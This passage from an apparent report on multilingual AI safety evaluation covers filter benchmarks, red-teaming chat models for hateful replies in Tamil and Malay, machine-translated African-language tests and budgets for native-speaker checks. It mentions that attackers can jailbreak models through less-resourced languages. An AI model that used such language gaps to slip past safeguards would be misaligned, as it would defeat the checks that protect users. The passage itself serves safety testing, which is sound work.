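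High scores are hard to interpret too. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged every text would score about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 filters in the study. Qwen3Guard's 83.3 in Tamil could mean that it separates unsafe texts from safe ones or that it flags Tamil too readily. A developer choosing a filter would also need to know its false-alarm rate in each language.

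These results cover only filters, so they don't show which languages are weakest for chat models. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on hateful statements in English and the same four languages. SeaLLM, a model adapted for Southeast Asia, replied hatefully 14.6% of the time in Tamil and 1.2% in Malay. For Mistral, the rates were 7.9% and 9.7%. GPT-4o mini stayed below 0.4% in every language. All these models are now old, but the order of the languages differed between them, which shows why a developer can't use a filter's results to decide which languages to test on a chat model.

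Chua and colleagues present their method as a template for other places but acknowledge that they have tried it only in Singapore. The method would be harder to repeat in Cambodia, because the Singapore team had access to language professionals in all three target languages and to models that already handled Singlish fairly well.

### Ten African languages and 80 checks

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar protocol to more languages with far fewer human checks. Its seed queries came from a Google project in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries. The paper used an English subset of these. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a safe answer, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into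 11 African languages.

A model scored the quality of the translations. To set a passing score, Abdullahi and colleagues had one native speaker each of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa review 20 items. The speakers judged that the meaning generally survived at scores above 70%, and the team applied that threshold to the other languages without having native speakers check it. The team acknowledges that the same threshold may not suit every language.

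The filtering left the fewest tests in the languages with the worst translations. All 435 Swahili items survived, compared with 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. The team dropped Tumbuka, which scored close to zero. The surviving items were the easiest to translate, so they may not test idioms and local expressions well. For Tumbuka, a team would have to start with native writers and could not use machine translation to expand their seeds.

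Developers can probably keep a judge's instructions in English when the conversations are in another language. The study tested 15 models as judges with everything in English, with African-language conversations and English rules, and with both in the African language. Eleven of the 15 did worse when the rules were translated too. The F1 score of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, fell from 98.5 to 87.6 and then to 76.5. Errors in the translated rules may explain part of the second drop.

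### Which judgments still need native speakers?

Telling a judge to consider local culture doesn't replace local knowledge. When Tasawong and colleagues added such an instruction, the score of a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text rose by 7.3 points on taboo-related prompts in the local languages, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3's by 2.7.

Translating replies into English before judging them works better for averages than for single replies. When *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared judgments of original and back-translated replies, the average results barely changed, but scores for individual replies correlated at only about 0.8. A team could use back-translation to get a rough failure rate, but should ask a native speaker before deciding that a particular reply is harmful.

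Checks by native speakers are often missing for lower-resource languages, where they matter most. For *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, native speakers scored 400 replies each in English, Chinese and Hindi, and GPT-4o gave the same score for 85%, 81% and 78% of them. For lower-resource languages, the study only compared GPT-4o's labels on the original replies with its labels on English translations. This tests whether GPT-4o is consistent, but it could mislabel both versions in the same way. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* acknowledges that its 24% unsafe rate for one group of Yoruba prompts rests on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

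Finding out where local people disagree requires local annotators. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each prompt and reply about taboos, and marked cases without a clear majority as "sensitive" instead of forcing a decision. Thai annotators, for instance, disagreed about criticism of the royal family. Other teams could easily adopt the label, but they would need to find their own annotators, and Tasawong and colleagues could not find any for Khmer or Lao who met their requirements.

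### When the expert doesn't speak the language

Recruiting is even harder when the tests cover severe risks. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that designing and grading tests for advanced cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons takes both technical expertise and native fluency. A developer may find a virologist and a Khmer speaker, but no virologist who speaks Khmer natively.

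The two could work together, with the speaker translating and the virologist assessing the danger. If each needs five minutes per reply, 400 replies would take 67 person-hours, compared with 10 for three ordinary raters at 30 seconds each. The translator might also correct an error that would make dangerous instructions fail, or leave out a detail that makes them work. A second translator could check a sample, but the brief reports no tests of this or any other way of dividing the work.

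The brief also calls for tests that measure how much a model adds to what someone could already do. This requires a new baseline for each language, because a web search in Khmer may turn up less than one in English. A model that only repeats what is easy to find in English could therefore give a Khmer speaker real help. The risk also depends on the country, since the same advice is more dangerous where controls on biological materials are weak.

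The need for secrecy limits how much of the work a developer can outsource. Test questions may contain dangerous details, and each translator, translation service or labelling platform adds to the risk of a leak. Export controls may also prevent people in some countries from seeing the questions.

Since no developer can test every language in depth, the forum suggests full tests for priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. It recommends covering more languages when testing for jailbreaks, because an attacker can choose whichever one works. That could conflict with starting with the best-resourced languages, since attackers would have good reason to try those with fewer resources. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) rates 15 of 58 African languages as fully ready for safety benchmarks, 10 as mostly ready and 33 as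 emerging.

These are proposals from an industry body. The joint testing exercise strongly supports checking the judge separately in each language, but the tiers, the language-specific baselines and the pairing of experts with speakers remain untested.

### A budget for one language

The table estimates the human hours needed to add one language for ordinary harms, starting with a single model. All the times are assumptions. Each of the 100 native-written seeds has 28 machine-written variants, which makes 2,800 tests.

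| Task | Text | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define harms and write guidelines (five people, eight hours each) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Train three raters (four hours each) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Write 100 seeds (15 minutes each, plus 15 to find or make an image) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Prepare or check the variants | 5 | 52 | 66 |
| Label 400 random replies (three raters) | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Settle disputes over 5% of replies (three raters) | 7 | 14 | 7 |
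| **Total for 2,800 tests** | **99** | **173** | **185** |
| **Total for 28,000 tests** | **162** | **299** | **248** |

At $18 an hour, the text version costs about $1,800 in wages for 2,800 tests and $2,900 for 28,000. If each test costs one cent to run and judge, machine costs add $28 and $280, respectively.

The larger total assumes that the developer sends each of the 2,800 prompts ten times. For text, this raises the time spent on disputes from 7 hours to 70, while the other 92 hours stay the same. The developer can reduce this work by settling a random 140 of the 1,400 disputes. That is enough to estimate how often the judges are wrong in such cases, but it leaves most individual labels uncorrected.

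Running more tests doesn't make the estimate from the human-labelled sample more precise. If 5% of the 400 random replies are harmful, the margin of error is about two percentage points. It rises to more than three if replies from the same seed tend to fail together, with a correlation of 0.5.

The table's speech figures are based on one-minute replies and a language with no usable speech synthesis, so a person spends a minute recording each variant. Good synthesis would eliminate most of those 47 hours. Listening to the replies also triples the time for the random sample.

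Images add work only to preparing the prompts, since the model still replies in text. Shi and colleagues had to correct 18.5% of the image and text pairs in their multilingual benchmark by hand. At that rate, a team would spend about 23 hours checking 2,800 pairs and, at five minutes per correction, another 43 hours fixing about 500 of them. The team would also have little existing material to reuse. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which introduces safety filters for Southeast Asia, found only English benchmarks for testing them on images with text.

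The most doubtful assumption is that judges disagree on 5% of replies. Judges might disagree on 15% in a language that models know poorly, and settling disputes over 28,000 text replies would then take 210 hours. They might instead agree more often because they share blind spots, which would make the budget look too small, so a team should cut the random sample last.

Testing the next version of the model with the same 2,800 text prompts takes only 17 hours: 10 for a new random sample and 7 for new disputes. Each additional hour of writing by native speakers would add four new seeds, which together would yield 112 variants.
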